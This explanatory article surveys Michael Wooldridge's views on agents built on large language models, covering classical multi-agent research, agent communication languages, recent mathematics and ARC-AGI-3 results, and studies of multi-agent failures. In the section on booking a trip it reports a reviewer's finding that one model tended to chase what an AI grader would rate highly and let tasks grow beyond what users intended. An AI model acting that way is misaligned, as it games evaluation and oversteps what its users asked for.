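# Michael Wooldridge on AI agents built on large language models

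## Software agents before language models

An AI agent is a program that pursues goals a user has delegated to it, choosing its own actions in some environment. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, holds that the agents companies now build on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) revive a research programme more than three decades old. Wooldridge (2026) wrote in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, the abstract of a keynote to the field's annual conference, that the success of these models has "given new life to our old dream". Wooldridge, Bagoly and three colleagues (2025) argue in *Fetch.ai* that the people building the new agents mostly ignore lessons from the successes and failures of the older research.

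Wooldridge moved to Oxford in 2012 after twelve years as a professor at Liverpool. He wrote the main textbook on multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact, whether or not they share goals. In 1997 he founded AgentLink, a European research network on the subject, according to his Hertford College profile, *Professor Michael Wooldridge*. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes him as one of the field's recognised founders. He therefore took part in the history he describes, as did Nick Jennings, who wrote the field's best-known early paper with him. In *The Age of AI Societies*, Jennings (2026) agrees that today's agents use new technology but rest on older science. Agreement between two founders is weak evidence that their field matters. The papers from the time are better evidence because their writers had no language models to sell or criticise.

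### Two ideas that merged around 1990

By the mid-1980s academics were getting used to computer networks, and some AI researchers began to ask how several AI systems might work on a problem together. They called this cooperative distributed problem solving. At the end of the decade, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill used house design as an example in their survey *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*. Separate programs have expertise in the strength of materials, the space that rooms need, plumbing and wiring. Each works on its own part, but the parts have to fit together, so the room-layout program might send the others a rough sketch of the kitchen early on to let the plumbing and wiring programs concentrate on the right places.

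Durfee and his co-authors argued in their survey for using several programs instead of one bigger one because many problems are already spread out. Stations tracking aircraft from different places pick up different signals, and shipping all the raw data to one central machine would be slow and would leave everything dependent on that machine. Small specialist programs are also easier to build and debug. However, no single program has information about the whole problem, so the programs have to coordinate. Durfee and his co-authors warned that coordination can use more computing and communication than it saves, and they recommended settling for coordination that is good enough.

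They compared each program to a person in a team who can do useful work alone but needs the others to finish the job. Wooldridge's keynote abstract likewise describes a team of experts facing a problem too big for any one of them. He adds that the field later widened to include everything that happens when AI systems interact.

The other idea, which researchers started to imagine in the late 1980s, was software that would cooperate with the user on a task the way a human assistant does. An ordinary application such as Microsoft Word does almost nothing until somebody clicks a button or picks an item from a menu. As Wooldridge and colleagues put it, the only agent in that process is the user. In *Intelligent Software*, written for general readers, Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that people should stop issuing detailed commands and start delegating to programs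 that would watch for events and carry out long jobs, such as searches, without supervision. She thought the agents then on sale, which followed rules that the user had to write, hardly deserved the name.

Together, the two ideas describe a program that works for one person and deals with programs working for other people. In a 2020 interview with the ACM, the international society of computing professionals, Wooldridge asked why his Siri should telephone someone to arrange a meeting when it could contact that person's Siri directly.

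The merger also made the problem harder. Everyone designing the house shares a goal, but two people's diary assistants may well be trying to book different afternoons. Some early researchers had assumed that agents never have conflicting goals. That assumption is hard to keep once each agent has its own client, which is why negotiation protocols became such a large part of the field.

### The standard model and the 1995 definition

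By the mid-1990s, researchers had arrived at what Wooldridge and colleagues call the standard model. It also serves as a definition of AI as building agents to which people delegate their preferences, and which act rationally and autonomously to pursue them. Wooldridge began a talk in Singapore in January 2026 with the same idea, according to NTU's *Rethinking Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a student's account of the event.

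The model works as a cycle. A user gives the agent preferences. The agent perceives part of its environment, which could be a computer game, an operating system or a warehouse, and uses what it perceives to update a world model, its stored record of the environment's state. It reasons over that record, plans a course of action that should satisfy the preferences, and acts. It then perceives how the environment has changed and repeats the process.

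In one of Maes's examples, a manager wants her office kept informed of her meetings, and an email containing the word "meeting" arrives. The agent has stored the facts that she has an assistant called George, that assistants ought to know their boss's schedule, and that a message containing "meeting" may be about scheduling. It infers that George should have a copy and forwards the email. Somebody had to type in each of the facts it uses. Maes wrote that people had been trying to build agents like this for 40 years without producing a commercial one, because nobody had managed to write down the common sense that an agent needs outside a narrow domain.

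Engineers faced a second difficulty, which was how to combine the separate components (perception, learning, planning, reasoning) into a whole agent. A separate line of research on "agent architectures" grew out of this problem.

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) conceded that no definition of an agent had won general acceptance, and they worried that the word might become a "noise" term. They offered what they called a weak notion of agency, with four properties. The examples here come from the imagined digital assistant at the start of their article.

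- Autonomy: the agent operates without people directing each step, and has some control over its own actions and internal state. The assistant has ranked the day's email by importance before its owner looks at it.
- Reactivity: the agent perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes. A conference's decision on the owner's paper arrives while she is editing a file, and the assistant brings it to her attention at once.
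- Pro-activeness: the agent takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. The conference has accepted the paper, so the assistant looks up travel options, though nobody asked it to.
- Social ability: the agent interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some communication language. The assistant exchanges messages with other assistants and obtains a technical report its owner is likely to want.

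Later teaching material often gives three properties instead of four. *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems* (Payne, 2013), a set of lecture slides whose copyright Wooldridge shares, defines an intelligent agent as a system capable of "flexible autonomous action", where flexible means reactive, pro-active and social. The content is much the same, because autonomy has moved from the list of properties into the definition itself. In his lecture *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge says that if you take away any one of the properties, you are left with software you already have. A spam filter, for instance, reacts to every message but does not initiate actions.

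Social ability is the agent property whose meaning has expanded most since 1995, when it meant little more than exchanging messages. Thirty years later, Wooldridge and his Fetch.ai co-authors treat communication as a baseline and regard coordination and bargaining as the real social skills.

Many AI researchers wanted a stronger notion of an agent, in which designers describe or build it in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Wooldridge and Jennings used the example of a light switch to discuss the worry that this is mere anthropomorphism. One can consistently describe a switch as an obliging agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description is useless because the mechanical explanation is simpler. They thought that talk of beliefs becomes useful when a system is so complex that nobody can practically explain its behaviour from its workings.

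### Messages and shared vocabularies

An autonomous agent can refuse a request. In ordinary object-oriented programming, when one piece of code calls a procedure in another, the procedure runs. Early agent languages were instead designed so that agents could only send each other messages, mainly to share information or request an action.

The designers took the scheme from the philosophy of language, where J. L. Austin and John Searle had argued in the 1960s that to say something is to do something. In an example from Payne's slides, the same content, that the door is closed, can be expressed as a statement (the door is closed), a request (please close the door) or a question (is the door closed?). An agent communication language makes the difference explicit by attaching a label, called a performative, to the content.

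One of the best-known of these languages was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, developed by a research consortium that the US defence department's research agency supported. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a program that requests the price of IBM shares. Its message has the performative "ask-one", which requests a single answer. The content is an expression for IBM's price with the number left blank. Other fields name the receiver, the language of the content, and the vocabulary it uses. If the performative were "subscribe", the program would keep receiving answers. The software that delivers the message can use the performative and these other fields to route it, even if it cannot read the content.

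Payne lists three problems with KQML in practice. Its set of performatives kept changing, so it split into incompatible versions and one group's agents could not work with another's. Nobody had rigorously defined what the performatives meant. And no performative let an agent commit to a task, without which it is hard to see how other agents could plan around it.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body in Geneva, attempted a tidier version called FIPA ACL. In the published standard (FIPA, 2002), the performative is the only field that every message must have. FIPA also formally defined the basic performatives. To send an "inform" properly, an agent must believe the content is true, intend the recipient to believe it, and not already think that the recipient knows whether it is true. To send a "request", it must want the action done, believe the recipient can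 do it, and not believe that the recipient already intends to do it.

These conditions all concern the sender's internal state, so a recipient cannot check any of them from the message. The scheme therefore relies on what Wooldridge and Jennings had listed in 1995 as "veracity", the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate falsehoods. That assumption is easier to accept for programs within one laboratory than for programs written by strangers. Separately, FIPA cautioned developers that using the language without an agreed protocol, a fixed pattern for who sends what and when, would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

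Even a well-formed request fails if the two agents mean different things by "price". Researchers therefore built ontologies, formal vocabularies that define the terms of a subject and the relations between them. In Payne's illustration, Alice tells Bob that *Prey* is a science fiction novel. Bob has never heard of it, but he knows that novels are books and that books have authors and publishers, so he can infer that it has both. Researchers write such relations into an ontology so that a program can draw the same inference. Ontologies in heavy use today include SNOMED CT for medical records and Schema.org for labelling the contents of web pages.

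Getting people to agree on an ontology is hard. Finin and colleagues already expected many ontologies rather than a single shared one, and Payne passes on a remark by the AI researcher Pat Hayes that suggests why. An architect's model of a bridge records its load and tensile strength, while an army's model records the munitions required to destroy it.

### Why the idea did not spread

Expectations for agent technology were high in the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that it would be worth about US$3.5 billion by 2000. Some of the work lasted. Ontologies fed into knowledge graphs, large databases of linked facts. Wooldridge also told the BCS, the British computing society that gave him its Lovelace Medal in 2020, that the field's concepts and algorithms had become a standard part of computer science. But programmers never adopted multi-agent systems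 as a general way of building software, as they had adopted object-oriented programming. Wooldridge and his Fetch.ai co-authors give four reasons for this.

They begin with preference elicitation, the task of getting users to express what they want in a usable form. A human assistant booking a flight from London to Delhi should see that a nine-hour stopover in Moscow is not worth it to save £10. Travellers would not think to state this preference, and they have countless others like it. Programs of the time lacked the background knowledge to fill these gaps, and language models now supply much of it. They connect this lack with the fate of Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that attracted ridicule in the late 1990s before the company quietly dropped it. Maes's complaint at the time about missing common sense supports their view.

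Poor language interfaces also limited software agents. Somebody driving a car can in practice use an agent only by speaking to it, and speech and language software was not good enough for that. Even Apple's Siri, which came later, at first handled only a narrow range of topics with a more or less pre-programmed vocabulary, and advertising had led its users to expect much more. PCs and handheld devices also could not run AI powerful enough to make an agent useful.

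The last reason, which they call perhaps the most important lesson, is that agent platforms fitted badly with the tools and habits of working programmers. Too many were plainly academic products, and developers ignored them.

This account rests on the recollection of experienced people, without adoption figures or a survey of developers to support it. Three of the five authors, Attila Bagoly, Jonathan Ward and Gabriel Licks, work for Fetch.ai; Wooldridge and Emanuele La Malfa are at Oxford. Fetch.ai sells an agent platform, with its own digital token and a language model that has paid tiers, and later sections present these products as the remedy for the failings the report describes. Of the report's lessons, the one about developers' tools suits Fetch.ai best. It may still be right, and KQML's incompatible versions can only have made developers' work harder.

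None of the four reasons concerns interaction between agents. Two are about the user, one is about hardware and one is about programmers. Classical multi-agent research, which predates language models, already had message languages and shared vocabularies, but these were not enough to make its systems catch on. Personal assistants later reached the public without them. In the 2020 interview, Wooldridge counted Siri, Alexa and Cortana as the software agent dream come true, except that they did not deal with one another. This history gives good reason to think that better language abilities would revive interest in agents, but much less reason to think that the new agents need the old methods of interaction. That part of Wooldridge's case has to rest on how language-model agents behave now.

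## What language models add to agents, and the limits Wooldridge sees

In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions and can call tools such as web services. Wooldridge has a funded project to build such agents. According to its description in Schmidt Sciences' *Michael Wooldridge*, language models should make agents more powerful and useful in many more places. Wooldridge thinks the models have some of the abilities an agent needs but lack others. Booking a trip requires most of these abilities.

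### Booking a trip

Wooldridge (2025), in *AI will book your holiday, but won't clean your kitchen… yet*, told business readers that an agent could not only help them plan a trip to Lausanne but also use web services to book the flight, ground transport and hotel. Suppose a traveller in London types that she has a meeting in Lausanne at nine on Tuesday and wants nothing daft to save a tenner. An agent of the 1990s had no way to work out that she needed to fly on Monday, or that "daft" covers changing planes at three in the morning.

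Wooldridge and colleagues think language models are extremely good at picking up such preferences, even from slang, and that this does much to solve preference elicitation. Language models also remove the old problem of clumsy interfaces, since the traveller can make her request in her own words.

The agent then has to turn the request into jobs: booking a flight to Geneva on Monday, a train from the airport, and a hotel near the meeting. Wooldridge and his co-authors call AutoGPT, released in 2023, the first agent platform based on a language model. It split a task into smaller tasks and kept splitting those until the software could do each one directly. A language model has learned from its training text many of the everyday facts that programmers once had to type in.

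A language model on its own only produces text, so developers give it a list of functions with a description of each. When it needs flight times, it writes the name of a function and the inputs, such as the date and the airports. Ordinary software calls the function and adds the airline's reply to the model's input text, and the model then picks its next step. This is close to the perceive, plan and act cycle of the standard model, with the growing text in place of the stored world model. The heavy computing can happen in a data centre, so a weak phone is no longer an obstacle. Programmers already use many of the services that the agent calls.

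AutoGPT could use the web while it worked and could potentially buy things there. Wooldridge and his co-authors found it most interesting that AutoGPT turned a passive chatbot into something pro-active "in exactly the way that was envisaged decades ago". That comparison is a little generous, because the assistant imagined in 1995 acted unasked, whereas AutoGPT chose its own steps only after a person had set the goal. Their report describes most later frameworks as simple automation scripts, for jobs such as sending a customised message to every LinkedIn contact.

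In his 2025 article Wooldridge sorts agents into three levels of rising complexity and value:

- Customer service agents, which might handle a bank's enquiries and change accounts on a customer's instructions.
- Agents that automate a process, such as suggesting a holiday and then booking it.
- Agents that converse with each other to solve problems, for example to improve a process as full of regulations as planning applications.

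A single agent can do the work of the lower two levels. Planning applications would need social ability, which Wooldridge and his co-authors consider weak in current systems.

Wooldridge says in his title that AI will book your holiday, but he gives no figures for how often an agent ends up with the right ticket on the right day. Newer models may not always be better at understanding what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and found that it could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. He had thought "those days were behind us". He also found that it tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly and to let tasks grow beyond what the user intended. This is one reviewer's judgement of one model, though he reports that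 most users' feedback was negative too. It is evidence against assuming that greater intelligence will solve preference elicitation, a problem that matters more once the program can spend money.

### Reasoning and planning

Wooldridge and colleagues were much more critical of language models' reasoning. In October 2025 they wrote that research had "debunked" the early speculation that the models could do zero-shot abstract reasoning and planning, which means solving a new kind of problem without worked examples to copy. They regarded chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, as a tentative remedy. They also reported the criticism that fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a particular kind of task, essentially stores solutions for the model to recall later.

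Results in mathematics have since put these doubts to a hard test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, releasing a large batch of results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of open problems in the batch at 372, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

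Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is about how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so the focusing is usually far milder than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and the key was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

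The model could not have recalled a proof of this conjecture, because nobody had one. The suggestion that models only retrieve stored solutions is therefore wrong as a general account, and it is no longer reasonable to call their reasoning tentative. "Debunked" is still accurate in a narrow sense, because the failures concerned models that answered more or less at once. Leech and colleagues estimate that the results of 6 October took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. But somebody building an agent can let it think for three hours, so the narrow sense has little bearing on what agents can do.

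ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, comes closer than a proof does to testing whether an agent can make plans that work in an environment. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent matched or beat the human baseline on every level. The best score the organisers had verified on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

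By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by the organisers, ARC Prize. In that setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, though Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this also required the special setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes.

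OpenAI had run into the same gap between setups in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in graph theory but did badly on the puzzles. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the scores tripled once the software around the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed the history. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Much of the apparent inability to plan was forgetting, which developers could fix without changing the model.

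So the pessimism about planning from October 2025 is also out of date, at least for small worlds with clear feedback. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was probably a genuine advance, but he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Booking travel is a modest example, because fares change while the agent compares them, websites fail halfway through a payment, and a wrong move costs money instead of points.

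### Truth, consistency and the physical world

Wooldridge set out a broader list of limits on 18 February 2026 in his Michael Faraday Prize Lecture at the Royal Society, "This is not the AI we were promised". According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that he was not attacking AI and called today's systems "quite marvellously weird". He argued that they are often inconsistent, struggle to revise their beliefs coherently given new information, and are disembodied. The Royal Society's advance notice, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*, was harsher, stating that the models "simply don't know, and can't tell, what is true", have no sense of the limits of their knowledge, and are "hopelessly inconsistent" and "comically suggestible". Some of these criticisms are now more accurate than others.

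Wooldridge had already warned in his 2025 article that language models "lie convincingly, and a lot", by which he meant that their errors are plausible enough to mislead. The October mathematics gives some support to this, since the model evidently did original work but also produced wrong proofs that looked finished. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Those 17 were a little under 5% of the 372 released. The model's unfiltered error rate may well have been higher, since OpenAI decided what to publish.

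Lean catches such errors, but no equivalent tool can check whether a hotel's front desk is open at midnight. An agent can query the hotel's booking system instead of relying on what the model learned in training. This should remove many errors, though the model can still misread the answer. How often models get everyday facts wrong has to be measured directly, because their performance in mathematics is a poor guide to it.

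Consistency also needs its own test, such as asking the same question in several wordings and counting the contradictions. An inconsistent travel agent might tell the traveller that the last train leaves at 22:40 and then book a flight that lands at 22:30, leaving ten minutes to catch it. "Hopelessly" does look too strong for systems that can produce a long, consistent proof. But Lean rejects any proof whose steps don't fit together, so we can tell little from a published proof about how many incoherent attempts came before it.

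The claim about belief revision has held up least well. If an airline cancels the Monday flight, a good agent has to change every part of the plan that depended on it, including the train and perhaps the hotel. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple form of this skill. A player starts with guesses about what the coloured shapes are and what each action does, and has to drop the wrong ones as evidence comes in. A system that revised its beliefs badly could not match human efficiency on nearly every level. But the games have one player and fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to a conversation in which a customer keeps changing her mind.

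Wooldridge used "disembodied" to mean that the systems lack awareness of the time, the state of the world, and any meaningful engagement with it. This is a fair description of a chatbot answering from its training data, but it fits an agent less well, because an agent that can read a clock and look up a flight's status has some access to the time and the state of the world, even if only through text. In their joint report, Wooldridge and colleagues used the same word for what a language model was before AutoGPT connected it to the web.

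Wooldridge sees physical work as a limit. He writes in his 2025 article that AI can handle PhD-level mathematics, but no robot could walk into an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, clean it and load the dishwasher. He concludes that "we don’t yet have AI that can do what a minimum-wage worker can." The comparison now understates AI's mathematical ability, because a proof of the local smoothing conjecture is well beyond what a PhD normally demands. Testing the claim about kitchens requires evidence from robots in homes they have never seen. Proofs and puzzles can't provide that evidence, since a puzzle player receives a perfect grid of cells and doesn't have to handle objects such as wet glasses. His conclusion about minimum-wage workers was too broad even in 2025, because answering routine enquiries is often badly paid work, and he had just listed it as the simplest level of agent.

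### Pattern matching and "algorithmic intelligence"

These complaints rest on a claim about how the models work. According to Hertford College's report of the lecture, Wooldridge said that language models operate mainly by matching patterns over vast amounts of data. He contrasted this with what he called "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. A conventional route finder works this way. Given a table of fares, it returns the cheapest connection every time, and a programmer can prove that it will. A language model given the same task generates a likely continuation of the text, which may be correct but is not guaranteed to be.

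Success at tasks cannot refute this claim, because a system might reach right answers through very sophisticated pattern matching. The model found the local smoothing proof, but the proof is certain because Lean checked it, and Lean is exactly what Wooldridge means by algorithmic intelligence.

The line is harder to draw when a model builds its own algorithms. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. By the team's own measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to the model itself. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without that scaffolding. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs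 explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. He also said that nobody outside knows how robust the ability is, and complained that little is known about how the system works. Astra's notes are behaviour too, and they don't show what kind of process inside the network produced them.

Wooldridge may therefore be right about the language model on its own, even if the distinction matters less for agents, which can contain both kinds of machinery. A sensible booking agent would use the language model to interpret the request and a conventional program to compare the fares and check the dates before making any payment.

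Even then, somebody has to make sure that the program is checking the right thing. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, which reviews another of OpenAI's computer-checked proofs, on a theory in particle physics. A computer could check whether the proof was valid, but it was harder to establish whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak, and the physicists had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Similarly, a fare checker can confirm that a ticket is the cheapest one for Monday even if the traveller would have to change planes at three in the morning.

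## How agents communicate and coordinate

An agent that deals with other agents needs social ability, which Wooldridge and his co-authors think language-model agents mostly lack. They make this argument in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025), a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Wooldridge is the last of its eight authors. The paper argues that people who build multi-agent systems from language models have borrowed the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its principles, and warns that they may lose time on problems that classical work in the field has already addressed. Since a position paper argues for a view without testing it, the strength of its case depends heavily on the evidence it cites. Botti (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, though he is also an agent researcher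 defending his own field.

### Models trained alone

La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models are reactive and pro-active, but object that developers train each model to answer a user, not to work with other models. To make a team, a developer typically prompts one copy of a model to act as a programmer and another to act as a tester, then passes the output of one to the other, so the cooperation comes from the surrounding software. Sometimes the team is just several copies voting on an answer. La Malfa and colleagues use "social agent" to mean one that can work out what another agent is trying to achieve, and negotiate with it or enlist its help. They want developers to include cooperation and competition in a model's original training, because they doubt that role prompts and later fine-tuning are enough.

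As evidence, they cite a finding that 37% of failures in these systems come from poor coordination between agents. It comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,642 records of multi-agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general tasks, using seven open-source frameworks. Six experts read about 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and listed 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of the collection. Its labels matched the experts' fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

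In the final version of the study, coordination accounts for about 32% of the failures, so the 37% presumably comes from an earlier draft. System design accounts for 44%, including agents that repeat steps they have already done (the most common failure, at 15.7%) or don't recognise that the task is finished. The other 24% are failures to check the result. In one of these, a team wrote a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess.

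Even 32% seems too high, because the largest item in it, at 13.2%, is an agent doing something other than what its own reasoning recommended, which an agent working alone can also do. Without that item, the share falls to about 19%. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%, and withholding crucial information for 0.85%.

In one of the rare cases, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't mention the required username format, its supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues attribute such errors to models being poor at identifying what information another agent needs, which supports the charge about social ability. But their repairs to ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, involved no social training. With the same underlying model, giving the chief executive the final decision raised the success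 rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the original goal raised it by 15.6%.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. Most of the records come from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models given identical inputs and definitions disagreed about why multi-agent runs had failed. *MASIF* (2026) reused only 1,048 of the records after filtering out those whose outcome it could not verify or reproduce.

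### Taking turns

Agents are asynchronous if they run at the same time and send or receive messages at unpredictable moments. For example, one agent might search for flights and send fares to a second agent as it finds them. If new fares arrive while the second agent is still processing earlier ones, the system needs a queue to hold the new fares or a way to make the sender wait. Making agents wait can cause deadlock, in which two agents each wait for the other and neither can continue.

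La Malfa and colleagues say that most language-model systems avoid these problems by running agents one after another, or in parallel without real interaction. They searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 and found 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous agents, all from 2024 or earlier. A footnote cites a reading list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents, but they didn't screen those papers for asynchrony, so the two numbers can't show what share of the literature covers it.

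Wooldridge and his co-authors also object to how existing systems handle asynchrony. Microsoft's AutoGen framework supports asynchronous calls, but the developer has to define one for each action and event, which makes bugs more likely. They want frameworks in which agents are asynchronous by default and taking turns is the exception.

Anthropic's research system from June 2025 fits their description. A lead agent sends out several subagents to search at once, but it waits for them all to finish before going on, which creates a bottleneck, according to a summary of the company's account, *multi agent research system*. Anthropic took another approach in an experiment where agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a machine can run. According to course slides from UT Austin, each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared code repository, worked on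 its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and then deleted the file. The agents didn't have to take turns, and they needed no agent communication language, only the version-control software that programmers already use. The criticism was fair for many systems of the time, but ordinary concurrent programming can solve at least part of the problem.

### Free text and fixed formats

La Malfa and colleagues give "A car is coming" as an example of an ambiguous message, since it could be meant to inform, warn or command. They explain this with Austin's theory of speech acts but use his terms loosely, as though a statement, a warning and a request belonged to three different levels. In standard usage, the *locutionary* act is uttering meaningful words. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as informing or warning. The *perlocutionary* act is the effect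 on the hearer, who may take fright or step back from the kerb. A *performative* is an utterance that performs the act it names, as "I promise" does. Informing, warning and commanding are all illocutionary acts, and the receiver has to work out which one the sender meant. KQML and FIPA ACL dealt with this by labelling every message.

It's unclear how much today's models need the label. A model that can work out what a traveller means by "nothing daft" can probably interpret "a car is coming" in context, but interpretation from context may not be reliable enough when a message authorises a payment.

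As evidence of harm, La Malfa and colleagues cite CAMEL, an early framework in which two models give each other instructions. Its developers saw the models swap roles, repeat themselves and get stuck in endless exchanges. La Malfa and colleagues blame an overreliance on free text, but labelling each message would not obviously keep a model in its role, and it would not have prompted the phone agent to mention the username format. A form with a required username field would have prompted the agent, but only if somebody had foreseen the need for that field.

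Fixed formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a framework that requires models to reply in a set format. With a small model, formatting mistakes accounted for 53% of the errors on one test and 57% on another. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes.

Developers have meanwhile begun to adopt communication standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises messages between an agent and outside tools or data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises messages between agents from different providers. Wooldridge wrote in 2026 that both were spreading quickly, and the position paper welcomes such efforts. These standards let an agent read messages from unfamiliar systems. But Cemri and colleagues point out that coordination errors occur even among agents in the same framework, which can already read each other's messages.

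Wooldridge had already helped to design a compromise between free text and fixed formats. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presented Agora, a protocol in which agents use fixed routines for frequent messages and free text for rare ones, or when a routine breaks down. In the demonstration, a tour company's agent first asks a weather agent for a forecast in plain English. After several requests, the two models negotiate a format in which the question contains a place and a date, and the answer contains the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather. They write this down in a "protocol document", and each model writes a short program to handle its side. From then on, the programs exchange the data without either agent calling its language model. Other agents can download the document and use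 the same format.

Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while each exchange in free text cost $0.020, so the investment paid off by the third request. Marro and colleagues then ran 1,000 requests through a network of 100 agents, which cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with free text alone. Agora saves money because a short program is far cheaper to run than a language model, and that remains true although prices have changed since 2024. These figures support the complaint that free text is expensive, but they don't measure how often it leads to misunderstandings.

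### Who does the shared errand?

Agents that understand each other perfectly may still have different goals. Suppose two agents run errands for two flatmates. Each has to buy milk for the flat and do one errand of its own, and each errand takes one unit of work. If they don't cooperate, each does two units, for a total of four. Only one of them needs to buy the milk, so they can reduce the total to three. But the agent that buys it still does two units while the other does one, so each is better off if the other goes.

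A fair coin toss solves the problem. Each agent has an even chance of saving 1, so each has an expected gain of 0.5, and neither can end up worse off than without the deal.

Wooldridge and colleagues use duplicated tasks like this one to explain what classical research on negotiation achieved. Researchers designed protocols in which each agent proposes a division at every step until they agree, and proved that the outcome would be fair in a precisely defined sense. An agent with more memory or a faster processor would get no advantage. Under some protocols, an agent could even reveal its program code, and the other agent provably could not exploit this. The coin toss has this property too, since B gains nothing from knowing that A will accept a fair toss.

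Such guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and the errands show what can go wrong without them:

- Both agents have to report their errands truthfully. If A conceals y, B will buy the milk anyway, and A gains 1 instead of 0.5.
- The costs have to be equal, or the protocol has to allow for the difference. If buying milk costs A 1 and B 3, a coin toss sends the wrong agent half the time. It would be better for A always to go and for B to pay something in return.
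- Each agent has to act rationally on its owner's behalf, which here means minimising the expected cost.

Two language models negotiating in free text have no such protection, because one may be more persuasive or more easily persuaded than the other. A developer could instead have each model find out what its user wants and leave the coin toss to a conventional program that neither side can rig.

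### One orchestrator or many equals

Most language-model systems avoid bargaining by using an orchestrator, a central program or model that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. An orchestrator would send A to buy the milk. Wooldridge and colleagues call the preference for this design "centralization bias" and list four drawbacks: the whole system can fail if the orchestrator fails, the orchestrator becomes overloaded as the number of agents grows, the other agents lose some of their autonomy, and passing every message through it causes delays. They concede that the design makes systems easier to build and debug, and Fetch.ai's own platform includes a language-model orchestrator.

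The position paper also presents the opposing view, that orchestrators and workflows written by people are enough even for complex systems. On this view, agents are components, so they don't need social training.

In his 2026 keynote abstract, Wooldridge singles out co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's problem-solving system, as having exactly the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago. That structure was a team of experts, which can have somebody in charge, so the example doesn't rule out central control. The abstract also doesn't compare co-Scientist with a single agent, so the example shows that the old structure has returned but not that it works better.

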